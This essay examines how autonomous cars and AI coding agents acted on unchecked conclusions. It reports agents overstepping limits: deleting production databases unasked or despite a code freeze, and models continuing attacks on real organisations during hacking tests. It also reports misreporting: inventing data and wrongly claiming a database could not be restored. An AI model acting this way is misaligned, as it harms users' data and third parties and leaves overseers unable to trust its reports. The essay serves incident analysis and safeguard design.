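v² = u² − 2ad

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
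|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Within both of Uber's limits | 30 to 35 mph |
| 7 metres per second squared at once | About 17 mph |
| The most the car could manage on that road, at once | 0, stopping about 5 feet short |

The last two rows are optimistic because brakes take time to respond. Even so, the estimate shows that removing the delay alone would have changed little. Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car could not have lost much speed in 1.2 seconds, and Uber's rule against braking for an unavoidable crash would have prevented it from braking at all. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression of braking "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in an experimental system, but criticised the decision to combine it with a ban on braking only to make a crash less severe.

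The estimate leaves out that braking also delays the car's arrival, which gives the pedestrian more time to walk clear. Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved her this way. Uber had switched it off whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system began to brake 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed ideal sensors, but in an independent track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, the same car model also either avoided a dummy or slowed down greatly before hitting it.

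After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It removed the delay in stages, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and let braking build up four times as fast. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time. Most of that gain came from predicting her path correctly, which let the software react before the situation became an emergency.

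Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the delay. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so the result doesn't show that the delay was unnecessary at 45 mph.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her last glance down began about 6 seconds before the impact and lasted 5 seconds. According to the board, an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to prevent the collision or make it less severe.

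The software was supposed to give the safety driver a second to take over, but it didn't signal when that second began, so the design depended on her attention. The extra second was of little use if she wasn't watching the road, and if she was, she could have acted well before it began.

The board also found that Uber had done little to make this human check reliable. People are poor at monitoring automation, and they get worse at it the less often it fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut from two operators per car to one, partly to put more cars on the road. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors, and traced both to the company's safety culture. It also listed the woman's decision to cross there, possibly while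 impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

### San Francisco: hit by one car, then another

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyze its collision, and published the technical analysis with parts blacked out as confidential (Cruise, 2024). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined Exponent's timeline with the findings of a law firm Cruise had also hired, and drew harsher conclusions about the car.

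The woman entered a crosswalk against the signal as the taxi and a Nissan in the lane to its left approached from across the junction. She crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan, which hit her at 21.7 mph without braking. The taxi's software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would cross the taxi's route. About two seconds after the Nissan hit her, she landed in the taxi's lane, 0.78 seconds before the taxi reached her. The taxi began to brake 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph.

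Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided the pedestrian. Drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and would then have needed more than a second to stop, but only 2.9 seconds passed between the two impacts. That conclusion seems fair, but a computer can react sooner. Exponent calculated that the taxi would have missed her if its software had ordered full braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. The taxi was tracking her when the Nissan hit her, about 2.1 seconds before that deadline. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's statement that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the taxi had reacted to the first impact.

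### The wrong conclusion and the evidence against it

After a collision, the taxi's software used the tracked position of the object just before contact to estimate which side of the car the object had hit, and chose how to stop accordingly. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that the lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact, and responded by pulling over to the edge of the road. After a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed put.

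| Seconds from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −0.25 | The software starts to brake and steer because something occupies the space ahead |
| 0 | The front bumper hits the woman, and the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her and triggers the anti-lock brakes |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | Her body resists the car's movement and triggers traction control |
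| 5.8 | Uneven wheel rotation triggers a fault response that ends the manoeuvre |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The taxi dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Koopman notes that it might have continued for up to 100 feet if the wheel fault had not ended the manoeuvre.

Several pieces of evidence contradicted a side impact before the car moved again. The software had just braked for something directly ahead. The anti-lock brakes had registered a disturbance at the left front wheel. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but didn't classify or track them. Only the camera images would have identified a trapped person by themselves, but together these signals were a strong reason to doubt the side impact.

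The taxi's wrong conclusion about the impact probably would not have made it move without a second mistake. The taxi was already in the lane nearest the edge of the road, which met the requirement for a pull-over, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane.

The Cruise car's move after the San Francisco collision was a clear case of premature commitment. Contrary evidence was available that would have called for an emergency stop, and the car could have checked it by standing still a little longer. Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within about 5 seconds of the collision, but it was already moving by then. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one of them saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet and heard the bumps, although the law firm couldn't interview that person to confirm it. Koopman argues that the car should have needed the remote assistants' permission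 before it moved. Exponent did not discuss that option, but it acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have investigated before driving on.

People at Cruise then made a similar mistake. At 12:16 a.m., its press team used a 14-second video that ended before the pull-over to draft a statement that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. The full 45-second video became available at 2:14 a.m., but the company's system didn't notify anyone until 6:28. By that morning, Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging, but they didn't correct the public account. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later, partly because, according to the state's motor vehicle department, Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging.

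### More time or a check

In Tempe, the software needed to react sooner, but the larger problem was that it kept discarding what it had learned. It began with a misjudgement and corrected it too late for the car to stop. Several more seconds of the same processing might only have produced more changes in classification. An attentive operator would have been a useful check, because she could have recognised a person crossing the road without relying on the software's categories.

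The San Francisco taxi also reacted late before the impact, and braking about half a second sooner would have avoided hitting the woman. After it stopped, however, it had time to spare. More reasoning about the same tracking data would not have helped, because the data placed her beside the car. The software needed to check its conclusion against data from the camera and wheels, or wait for a person to look.

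In Tempe, where the car was traveling at 43 mph, a fixed one-second delay used up most of the time left to brake. In San Francisco, the car was stationary and could have waited a second at little risk, but the wait would have helped only if the software or a person had used it to check for someone underneath.

### When both stillness and movement carry risk

Pulling over is a sensible default after the kind of collision the software had registered. If something has brushed the side of a car and is no longer touching it, staying in a traffic lane puts the car and anyone near it at risk of a second collision, and can block an ambulance. Koopman writes that San Francisco officials had already complained about Cruise cars obstructing emergency crews and traffic, so the company had good reason to want its cars out of the way.

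Engineers call the intended result a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the name is too strong, because the term refers to a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash but isn't necessarily the safest one available. The definition also largely leaves out the danger of reaching that state. The edge of the road might have been a safer place for an empty car, but this car could reach it only by dragging a person.

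A stationary car can do harm too. When the taxi finally came to rest, one of its tyres was on the woman's leg. The difference is that a car that stays still can usually move later, once someone has looked underneath, while nobody can undo the injuries from dragging. It should therefore wait for a check when:

(chance that someone is under the car) × (harm from moving) > (chance of a second crash while waiting) × (harm from that crash)

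Suppose the two harms are equally bad and the chance of another car hitting the taxi during a ten-second wait is one in a thousand. The taxi should then move only if the chance that somebody is underneath is lower than that. It had hit a pedestrian and lost track of her, so it had no basis for such a low estimate. On a motorway with fast traffic approaching, or on a railway crossing, the chance of a second crash could be high enough to justify moving sooner.

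Cruise changed the default in November 2023, when it recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the company said the defect made cars try to pull over in some cases when they should have stayed still, such as after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground in their path. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary on October 2.

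## AI agents that damaged live systems on an unchecked assumption

A coding agent seldom faces a deadline like the one in Tempe. It usually has time to check before acting, as the Cruise taxi did once it had stopped. If the agent pauses to look something up, the files and databases usually stay as they are and the user waits a little longer. Yet coding agents have erased live data in several cases since 2025, and in at least two of them a check lasting seconds would probably have prevented the loss.

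### PocketOS and the wrong volume

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one that its customers relied on. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave this order of events:

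1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that some login details didn't match.
3. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
4. It searched for an access token, which works like a password for programs and has nothing to do with the tokens of text a model writes. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created it for adding and removing web domains.
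5. It sent Railway one deletion request, and Railway's software carried it out at once.

The deletion took nine seconds. When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The volume held the production database, and Railway stored the backups on the same volume. The most recent copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from companies that no longer had any record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

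On April 27, Crane wrote that Railway had recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that the company keeps separate "disaster backups" off site, whether or not a customer has set up backups.

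PocketOS was partly lucky in how the agent deleted its data. Another Railway customer erased the contents of a database by mistake and asked for the same recovery in a forum thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The customer was told that the two cases were very different, because PocketOS had lost a whole volume and Railway keeps snapshots for that kind of event.

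### Where the accounts differ

The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to April 24. This fits Crane's post, which he wrote on a Saturday about a deletion the day before. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts it on "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage and the loss of months of data, and ChatAI writes that restoring the business took 30 hours. Both 30-hour figures probably come from Crane's remark that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything. By then his customers were already working again from the old backup, with a three-month gap in their records. That gap lasted a few days and was not the final loss.

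Crane and Railway also disagree about the access token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers over everything. According to Abdelwahab, Railway offered narrower kinds, but this one gave access to the whole account, and the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both sides agree that this token could delete the production volume. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* describes the agent as allowed to work with production-level access, which suggests that someone chose to grant it. By Crane's account, nobody at PocketOS knew that the token had such power.

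### What a check would have cost

Several checks were available before the deletion. The times here are rough estimates:

| Check | Time | What it would probably have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Look up which environment and service use the volume | Seconds | It held the production database |
| Read Railway's documentation on deleting volumes | A minute or less | Deleting a volume deletes its backups |
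| Ask the user | Minutes | Nobody wanted a deletion |
| Copy the data elsewhere first | Minutes or more, depending on its size | Nothing, but the mistake would have been reversible |

The agent's choice can be weighed like the stationary taxi's. Suppose that a one-minute check always catches the error and that a mistaken deletion takes a 40-hour week, or 2,400 minutes, to repair. The check is worthwhile if the assumption has more than a 1 in 2,400 chance of being wrong. The agent was using a token from an unrelated file on a volume it hadn't looked up, so it had no basis for being that sure of its assumption. The 40-hour estimate is low, since Crane expected sorting out the payment records alone to take weeks.

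If the agent assumed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, this was a clear case of premature commitment, but it is harder to establish whether the agent made that assumption.

### Replit and an instruction not to touch anything

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, a company whose users build software by describing what they want, deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent not to change code without his express permission. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse* reports that the agent had also been covering up bugs by inventing data. The article refers to the loss once as the company's codebase and once as its database, but most accounts describe a database. Replit's chief executive apologised publicly.

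This is more clearly a case of ignoring an instruction than of acting on an unchecked assumption. The freeze was only text in a prompt, so the agent could still change the database. Crane made the same complaint about his own project rules nine months later, calling such prompts "advisory, not enforcing".

The system made a more obvious unchecked claim after the deletion, when it told Lemkin that it couldn't restore the database. He checked by trying a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, and recovered the database, as a later press report in the AI Incident Database confirms. A user who believed the system might have started rebuilding the data by hand, and perhaps overwritten what was still recoverable.

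### Gemini CLI and the folder that wasn't there

The third case, also from July 2025, shows most clearly how one false conclusion can spoil every later step. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager with no background as a developer, was trying Gemini CLI, a Google agent that works through typed commands. He asked it to rename its working folder and move the contents into a new one. The agent correctly replied that it couldn't rename the folder it was in, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there instead.

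WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) retells what happened next, following Gupta's own analysis:

| Step | What the agent took to be true | What had happened, according to Gupta |
|---|---|---|
| Create the new folder | The command had worked | It had failed, and there was no folder |
| Move the first file | The folder existed | Windows gave the file the folder's name instead |
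| Move the other files | The earlier files were safe in the folder | Each file overwrote the one before |
| Move everything back, at Gupta's request | The files were in the folder | There was no folder to move them from |

Only the agent's first belief, that the folder existed, was directly about the outside world, and the rest followed sensibly from it. If the folder had existed, it would have been right to move the files there and to look there when bringing them back. Checking the later steps for consistency with the earlier ones would therefore have found no error. In the flight puzzles of 2023, ChatGPT also based its reasoning on a flight that didn't exist, but that error affected only its written answer, while here each step changed the disk.

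Part of Gupta's table of events is disputed. He wrote that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows command works and had used AI to help produce the analysis. Programmers on the discussion site Hacker News, in a thread that Frontpage reproduces, tested his explanation and found problems with it. One pointed out that Windows refuses to move several files onto a single file name, so the overwriting couldn't have happened in quite that way. Another noted that overwriting should have left one file with the new folder's name, but the session's output listed no such file. A third thought the folder might have existed and that the agent had looked for it in the wrong place. If so, the first false conclusion was a different one, about where the files had gone.

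In all of these versions, the agent continued without confirming the state of the disk. The usual remedy is a read-after-write check, in which a program makes a change and then reads back the result. Here, the agent could have listed the contents of the parent folder, which takes well under a second, if it had access. It may not have. It told Gupta that its security settings kept it from searching outside the project folder, and the new folder was supposed to be outside. If so, it could send commands that changed a place it couldn't inspect, and it should have asked Gupta to check his desktop, where he later looked for the folder and didn't find it. Moving a single file first and confirming that it had arrived would also have limited the damage to that file.

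### When the belief is right and the command is wrong

Checking the agent's belief doesn't prevent every accident of this kind. In a Cursor forum post, *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a user described asking an agent to move a folder to another drive. The agent moved it, then tried to delete the old folder, which was in fact empty. But it got the quotation marks in the command wrong, so Windows ran it as a command to delete the whole C: drive, and about 200 gigabytes were lost.

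In this case, confirming that the folder was empty would not have been enough to stop the agent from destroying the drive. A useful check would have examined the command as Windows would interpret it, or blocked deletions outside the project. The user had also turned on a setting that let the agent run commands without asking, so nobody reviewed this one before it ran.

### What an agent's confession is worth

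PocketOS's agent and Gupta's both wrote apologies. PocketOS's agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, and that it had "violated every principle" it was given. Gupta's wrote of its "gross incompetence" and called the loss of the files an irreversible failure. Crane presented his agent's reply as a confession, on the record and in writing, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advised readers to be skeptical of details the chatbot reported about itself.

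When Crane asked his question, the model's input contained the session so far, the rules it was supposed to follow, and a strong indication that something had gone badly wrong. Like any language model, it wrote a likely continuation of that input. After a disaster and the question "why did you do that?", a likely continuation is an apology with a list of broken rules. The model can write one without access to the process that produced the deletion.

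Some claims in such a reply are easy to test. If the agent writes that it never read Railway's documentation, somebody can search the session log for a visit to the documentation, and the evidence is then the log rather than the confession. The statement about staging is harder to test because it describes a belief, which the log can confirm only if the model wrote it down before acting. A model that had never considered which environment the volume belonged to would probably write the same sentence afterwards, since a mistaken guess is the most natural explanation of what happened.

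The models seem to have been reconstructing events in their replies. Gemini wrote that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently", which suggests that it was inferring the cause from the effects. It also wrote that it had sent the files to an unknown location, while Gupta concluded that it had overwritten them. PocketOS's agent overstated its guilt in one respect. The rule it quoted from its instructions prohibits destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of their code. Deleting a storage volume is arguably worse, as the agent wrote, but the quoted rule doesn't mention it. A person determined to accept all the blame might make the same mistake, as might a model trained to agree with an angry user.

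Programmers in the Hacker News thread argued about whether it is useful to ask a model why it acted as it did. One suggested making up a session, showing it to a model as its own work and asking for its reasons, and predicted that the model would invent some. Another defended the practice because a model can read a long session faster than a person and may spot a failed command. These views are compatible, since a model can find useful information in its log even if it can't reliably report its reasons for acting.

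Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence of why it acted than an explanation written afterwards, which may be a rationalisation. It isn't conclusive, because in some models the answer is set before the reasoning trace begins. The most convincing test would repeat the task many times with one fact changed, such as labelling the volume "production" in half of the runs. If the agent deleted the volume just as often with the label as without it, a mistaken belief about staging would be a poor explanation for the deletion.

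### Haste, permissions and missing confirmation

Crane's figure of nine seconds measures how long the deletion took, so it doesn't show that the model reasoned too briefly beforehand. Neither Crane nor Railway reported that the agent had a small thinking budget or was under pressure to finish. More deliberation would not necessarily have helped, because the contents of the volume were at Railway and not in the model's input. With more time, the agent might have realised that it should look them up, but it might equally have become surer of its plan, as the medical models did when they reasoned between findings. The record supports haste only in the sense that the agents acted before getting evidence.

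The argument that excessive permissions were to blame is strongest for PocketOS. If the token had worked only for web domains, Railway would have rejected the deletion whatever the agent assumed. In Lemkin's case, too, the agent could write to a live database it had been told to leave alone. Fortune (2026) reports a related accident in which a small setup mistake on a new laptop confused an agent about which system was real. The agent was supposed to clean up duplicates but erased the production system. The owner, Grigorev, recovered his data with help from the hosting company and wrote that he had removed safety checks by letting the agent handle changes from start to finish.

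Permissions were a much smaller factor in the Gemini case, because Gupta wanted his files moved and the agent needed permission to move them. In any setting, tighter limits also make an agent stop and ask more often. Users tend to get tired of answering, which is presumably why people switch on automatic approval.

The record also supports the claim that the deletion at PocketOS had no confirmation step, although Railway's dashboard, which people use, already delayed the same deletion for 48 hours and let the customer undo it. The interface for programs deleted the volume immediately. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts had long relied on requests being carried out without further questions. An on-screen question would have given little protection, since an agent can type "yes". Crane therefore called for a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as an approval by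 text message. Railway instead extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs. An agent can still make the mistake, but the owner has two days to notice it, and scripts keep working. A stricter design would hold the deletion until the agent had produced evidence of what it was about to delete.

Permissions and the lack of an undo period best explain the damage at PocketOS. An unenforced instruction best explains the Replit incident, and the agent's failure to check the disk best explains the Gemini CLI one. None of these explains why the PocketOS agent tried to fix a login problem by deleting a volume. Limits on what an agent can do reduce the harm from a bad decision, but the cause of the decision still needs to be found, and the published evidence isn't good enough for that.

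### Models that took real companies for a simulation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, describes a better-documented set of cases, in which three of the company's models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's network. The models were told in their prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment.

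Anthropic's account does describe what the models took their targets to be, and it draws on reasoning that they wrote during the runs. This makes it stronger evidence than an apology written later. All three models began by treating the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. They differed in how they handled signs to the contrary:

| Model | Sign that the target was real | What the model did |
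|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It recognised in every run that the system was real | Continued the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It considered early on that it might be on the real internet | Argued itself back to the belief in a simulation and continued |
| An internal research model | The machine it had entered belonged to an account unconnected with the exercise | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

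Opus 4.7 had evidence that the system was real and continued anyway, so a lack of evidence can't fully explain its error. In two of the four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. (Elsewhere in the same account, Anthropic attributes this reasoning to every run in which a model recognised the system as real and continued.) These runs also caused what Anthropic considers the most serious harm, including access to several hundred rows of a real company's data.

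Mythos 5 is the closest of the three to the other cases here. Early in its run, it wrote that what it was about to do would be a real attack, and not acceptable, if this were the real internet. It then decided that this was not the real internet, partly because it didn't recognise the organisations vouching for the security of its connections, although they were genuine. It also noticed that the computers gave the year as 2026. The model presumably took this for an invented date because its training data ended earlier, but a real computer in 2026 would have shown the same year. Neither observation was much evidence of a simulation, and the model never returned to the question. When other computers began to run the harmful software it had published, it took them for scripted parts of the test, but 15 real systems ran the software in about an hour.

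The model explained away each sign separately, so the evidence never accumulated. Suppose the prompt makes a model 99% sure that it is in a simulation, or odds of 99 to 1. It then sees something ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds fall to 9.9 to 1, or about 91%. A second independent sign of the same strength brings them to roughly even. A model that explains away the first sign and returns to 99% before considering the second won't reach even odds. Uber's software made a comparable mistake in Tempe when it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her.

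Even 99% confidence would have been too low to continue. A model that continues at that confidence in a hundred such situations will attack a real organisation about once, whereas stopping here would have left one test unfinished.

Anthropic partly defends the models. It calls their belief arguably reasonable, because test environments often include realistic details and a realistic target therefore isn't clear evidence that the target is real. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, although it also writes that Mythos 5 went further than was ideal. The company has an obvious interest in this reading, though it was discussing an outside review with METR, which evaluates AI models. But the misconfiguration was certainly a human error, and the people involved had also relied on an unchecked assumption. The earliest incident dates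 from April, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until a review in late July. Trying to load a public web page from each test machine would probably have revealed it within minutes.

The internal research model was the newest of the three. Anthropic notes that the pattern is consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warns against relying on this because the three models faced different situations and nobody ran a controlled comparison. The newest model also broke into a real company's system before it stopped.

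### What incident collections can show about frequency

Several organisations collect reports of such events. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, lists the Gemini case as *Incident 1178*. Its editors link the entry to the Replit case as a similar event, and to Gupta's session log, so readers can check his account against the commands. Collections like this are useful for establishing that a kind of failure happens, that it happens with products from different companies, and how it unfolded.

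These reports can't show how often agents fail, partly because nobody knows how many tasks agents complete without incident. They are also a skewed sample of the failures. The Gemini entry rests on a single press article and might not exist if Gupta's agent had apologised less dramatically. The user who lost a C: drive wrote about it on a company forum, where a collection built on news reports could easily miss it. Mistakes that users catch in time rarely reach the press, so the archives contain almost nothing about checks that worked.

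Counts of these incidents are also unreliable. The AI Incident Database files later events that closely resemble an earlier one as variants of it, so its incident count can stay the same while failures increase. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from the news and summarises them with AI. OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) combines Gupta's lost files and an unrelated security flaw in the same product in one entry. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated September 1, a month after Anthropic's disclosure and up to five months after the events. A chart of incidents by month would therefore partly reflect when journalists wrote about them.

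Anthropic's review is unusual in giving the total number of runs examined. Of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, six ended with the model in a real organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500. The rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower. The tested models had instructions to break into something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its released products, while an ordinary coding agent has no such instructions but often has access to a live database.

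## Checks placed between a conclusion and an action

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database could have looked up what the volume held, but nothing required it to. Developers can build this step into the software around an agent, so that a conclusion has to pass a check before the agent acts on it. They must also decide which actions are worth checking, because every check takes time and an agent that checks everything may finish very little.

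### The rule for acting, checking or abstaining

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, give a rule for agents that keep notes from one session to the next. In their example, an agent can reasonably send printed documents, without asking, to a delivery address the user gave it sixty days ago. Before shipping something valuable there, it should confirm the address, and decline to ship if it can't. The address is equally likely to be out of date in both cases, so a score that rates only the memory can't show whether a check is worthwhile, and the agent also has to consider how much harm a mistake would do.

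The rule compares the expected losses of three choices. Let p be the chance that a premise of the action is false, L the loss from acting on a false premise, A the cost of abstaining, c the cost of a check and r the chance that the check gives the right result. Then:

loss from acting = p × L

loss from abstaining = A

loss from checking = c + q × min(A, p₁L) + (1 − q) × min(A, p₂L)

Here q is the chance that the check confirms the premise. The chance that the premise is false is p₁ after a confirmation and p₂ after a refutation. Each "min" means that the agent sees the result and then takes the cheaper of abstaining and acting. The three quantities follow from p and r:

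q = (1 − p)r + p(1 − r)

p₁ = p(1 − r)/q

p₂ = pr/(1 − q)

Suppose the premise has a 10% chance of being false and the check is right 90% of the time. Running the check incurs a loss of 0.5, and abstaining incurs a loss of 5. The check will confirm the premise 82% of the time. The chance that the premise is false falls to 1.2% after a confirmation and rises to 50% after a refutation.

| Loss from a wrong action | Act now | Check first | Abstain | Best choice |
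|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5 | Act |
| 100 | 10 | 2.4 | 5 | Check |
| 1,000 | 100 | 5.5 | 5 | Abstain |

When a wrong action means a loss of 10, acting has an expected loss of 5 even after a refutation, the same as abstaining. The check can't improve the decision, so the agent would waste the 0.5 spent on it. When a wrong action means a loss of 100, a refutation does improve the decision, because the agent can abstain and lose 5 instead of an expected 50.

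When a wrong action loses 1,000, the check is also useless, but here because the agent should abstain whatever the result. Even after a confirmation, acting carries a 1.2% chance of losing 1,000. That is an expected loss of about 12, more than twice the loss from abstaining. Skipping the check saves 0.5. With these numbers, checking is the best choice when a wrong action loses between about 16 and 360.

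A more accurate check extends that range. If the check were right 99% of the time, checking first would have an expected loss of about 2.0 at the highest stakes in the table, and it would remain the best choice until the loss from a wrong action reached nearly 4,000. With a perfect check, the expected loss would be 1.0 whatever the stakes.

Two weak checks can also make acting better than abstaining when one check can't. Suppose the agent runs a 90% check, runs a second, independent one only if the first confirms the premise, and acts only if both do. At a loss of 1,000, this plan has an expected loss of about 3.3, which is lower than the expected loss from abstaining. Repeating the same lookup wouldn't count as a second check, because it would probably repeat the same mistake.

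A planner that evaluates one check at a time would miss a pair of checks that are worthwhile only together, just as the short-sighted rule for observations stops too early. Wang and colleagues built a system called AMV-Guard that looks two checks ahead when no single check seems worthwhile. On their development data, looking ahead this way raised the share of safe actions the system carried out from 17% to 100%.

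### What the rule needs from its designers

The researchers tested AMV-Guard in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents send messages and change phone settings. They changed the simulated world behind the agent's back, so that many of its memories were out of date. An agent that never checked did harm in 66.7% of cases. One that ran every available check still did harm in 23.7%, probably in part because the researchers had made some checks unreliable and this agent didn't weigh their results against the possible loss. AMV-Guard let no harmful action through and carried out every safe one, while spending 38% less on checks. (About 7% of episodes still ended in harm once mistakes outside its control, such as a wrong plan, were counted in.)

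That zero depended on good estimates of p. When the researchers used raw confidence scores instead of correcting them against past errors, the system let harmful actions through in 65.8% of cases, almost as often as with no checks. An overconfident agent underestimates p, so under the rule it skips the check.

Someone also has to specify how much loss a mistake would cause. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the actions and memories the same and changed only this loss setting. AMV-Guard did no harm at the high setting, but at the medium setting it went ahead in nearly every case and did harm in 64.2% of them. A company that rated the deletion of a customer's database as a medium loss could get the same result.

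The system can check only the premises it lists, so an agent that has never considered which environment a volume belongs to won't check that. The system found fewer premises in unfamiliar settings. In a separate test on kinds of data absent from its training, the share of harmful actions rose to 15.2%.

In a second environment, AppWorld, too much checking kept agents from completing tasks. On 100 tasks, agents with no checks completed 35.5% and did harm in 19.0% of cases. Running every check reduced harm to 6.3%, but also reduced completion to 11.0%. Agents using AMV-Guard completed 28.0% and did harm in 7.9% of cases. The sample is small and the researchers transferred only part of the system, so it is uncertain exactly where AMV-Guard falls between no checks and every check.

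### Holding an edit until the agent has looked

AMV-Guard needs a probability and a loss for each action. A simpler design checks only whether the agent has looked at the relevant evidence. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents one for agents that fix bugs. These agents read a repository of a program's files, edit the code and submit the changes as a patch. An agent may read only the function it edits and miss the calling code that would have shown the edit was wrong.

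Their system, ECLoop, sits between the agent and the repository and works as follows:

1. A language model reads the bug report and an outline of the repository. It lists the evidence that the agent should see before each kind of edit and before submitting. For example, the agent should inspect the callers of a function before changing it.
2. Ordinary software turns each item into something it can test, by finding the actual callers or related classes in the code. It drops items that it can't test. Some items have to wait until the agent proposes an edit, because only then is it clear which function's callers matter.
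3. After every command, the software reads the log and marks off what the agent has inspected or run. It ignores the agent's own claims about what it has done.
4. The agent sees the items still missing and decides how to get them.
5. When the agent proposes an edit or a submission, the software looks up the items that apply to it. If any are missing, it holds the action and returns the list. It never holds reading, searching or diagnostic commands.
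6. After three holds on the same target, it lets the action through and records what was missing.

Xu and colleagues ran ECLoop on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports with hidden tests. They used two models, each in two agent programs:

| Agent program and model | Solved without ECLoop | Solved with ECLoop | Gain in points | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
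| mini-swe-agent, GPT-5-mini | 56.2% | 68.0% | 11.8 | −12.1% |
| mini-swe-agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 75.8% | 80.6% | 4.8 | −6.2% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5-mini | 40.4% | 50.8% | 10.4 | −5.4% |
| Codex CLI, MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.8% | 79.8% | 5.0 | −1.4% |

The gain in points was smaller for the stronger model because it had fewer failures left to fix. ECLoop cut the number of unsolved tasks by 17% to 27% in all four setups. It also turned between 9 and 16 successes into failures in each setup. The researchers attribute the few regressions with mini-swe-agent to edits that ECLoop released after three holds.

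The token counts include the call that writes the list of evidence, so the checks saved more tokens than they used. The researchers argue that an unsupported edit leads to a long series of failed attempts to make it work, and that reading two more files first uses fewer tokens. The savings only partly fit this explanation. GPT-5-mini in Codex CLI failed most often and so had the most wasted effort to avoid, yet it saved a smaller share of its tokens than MiniMax-M2.5 did in mini-swe-agent.

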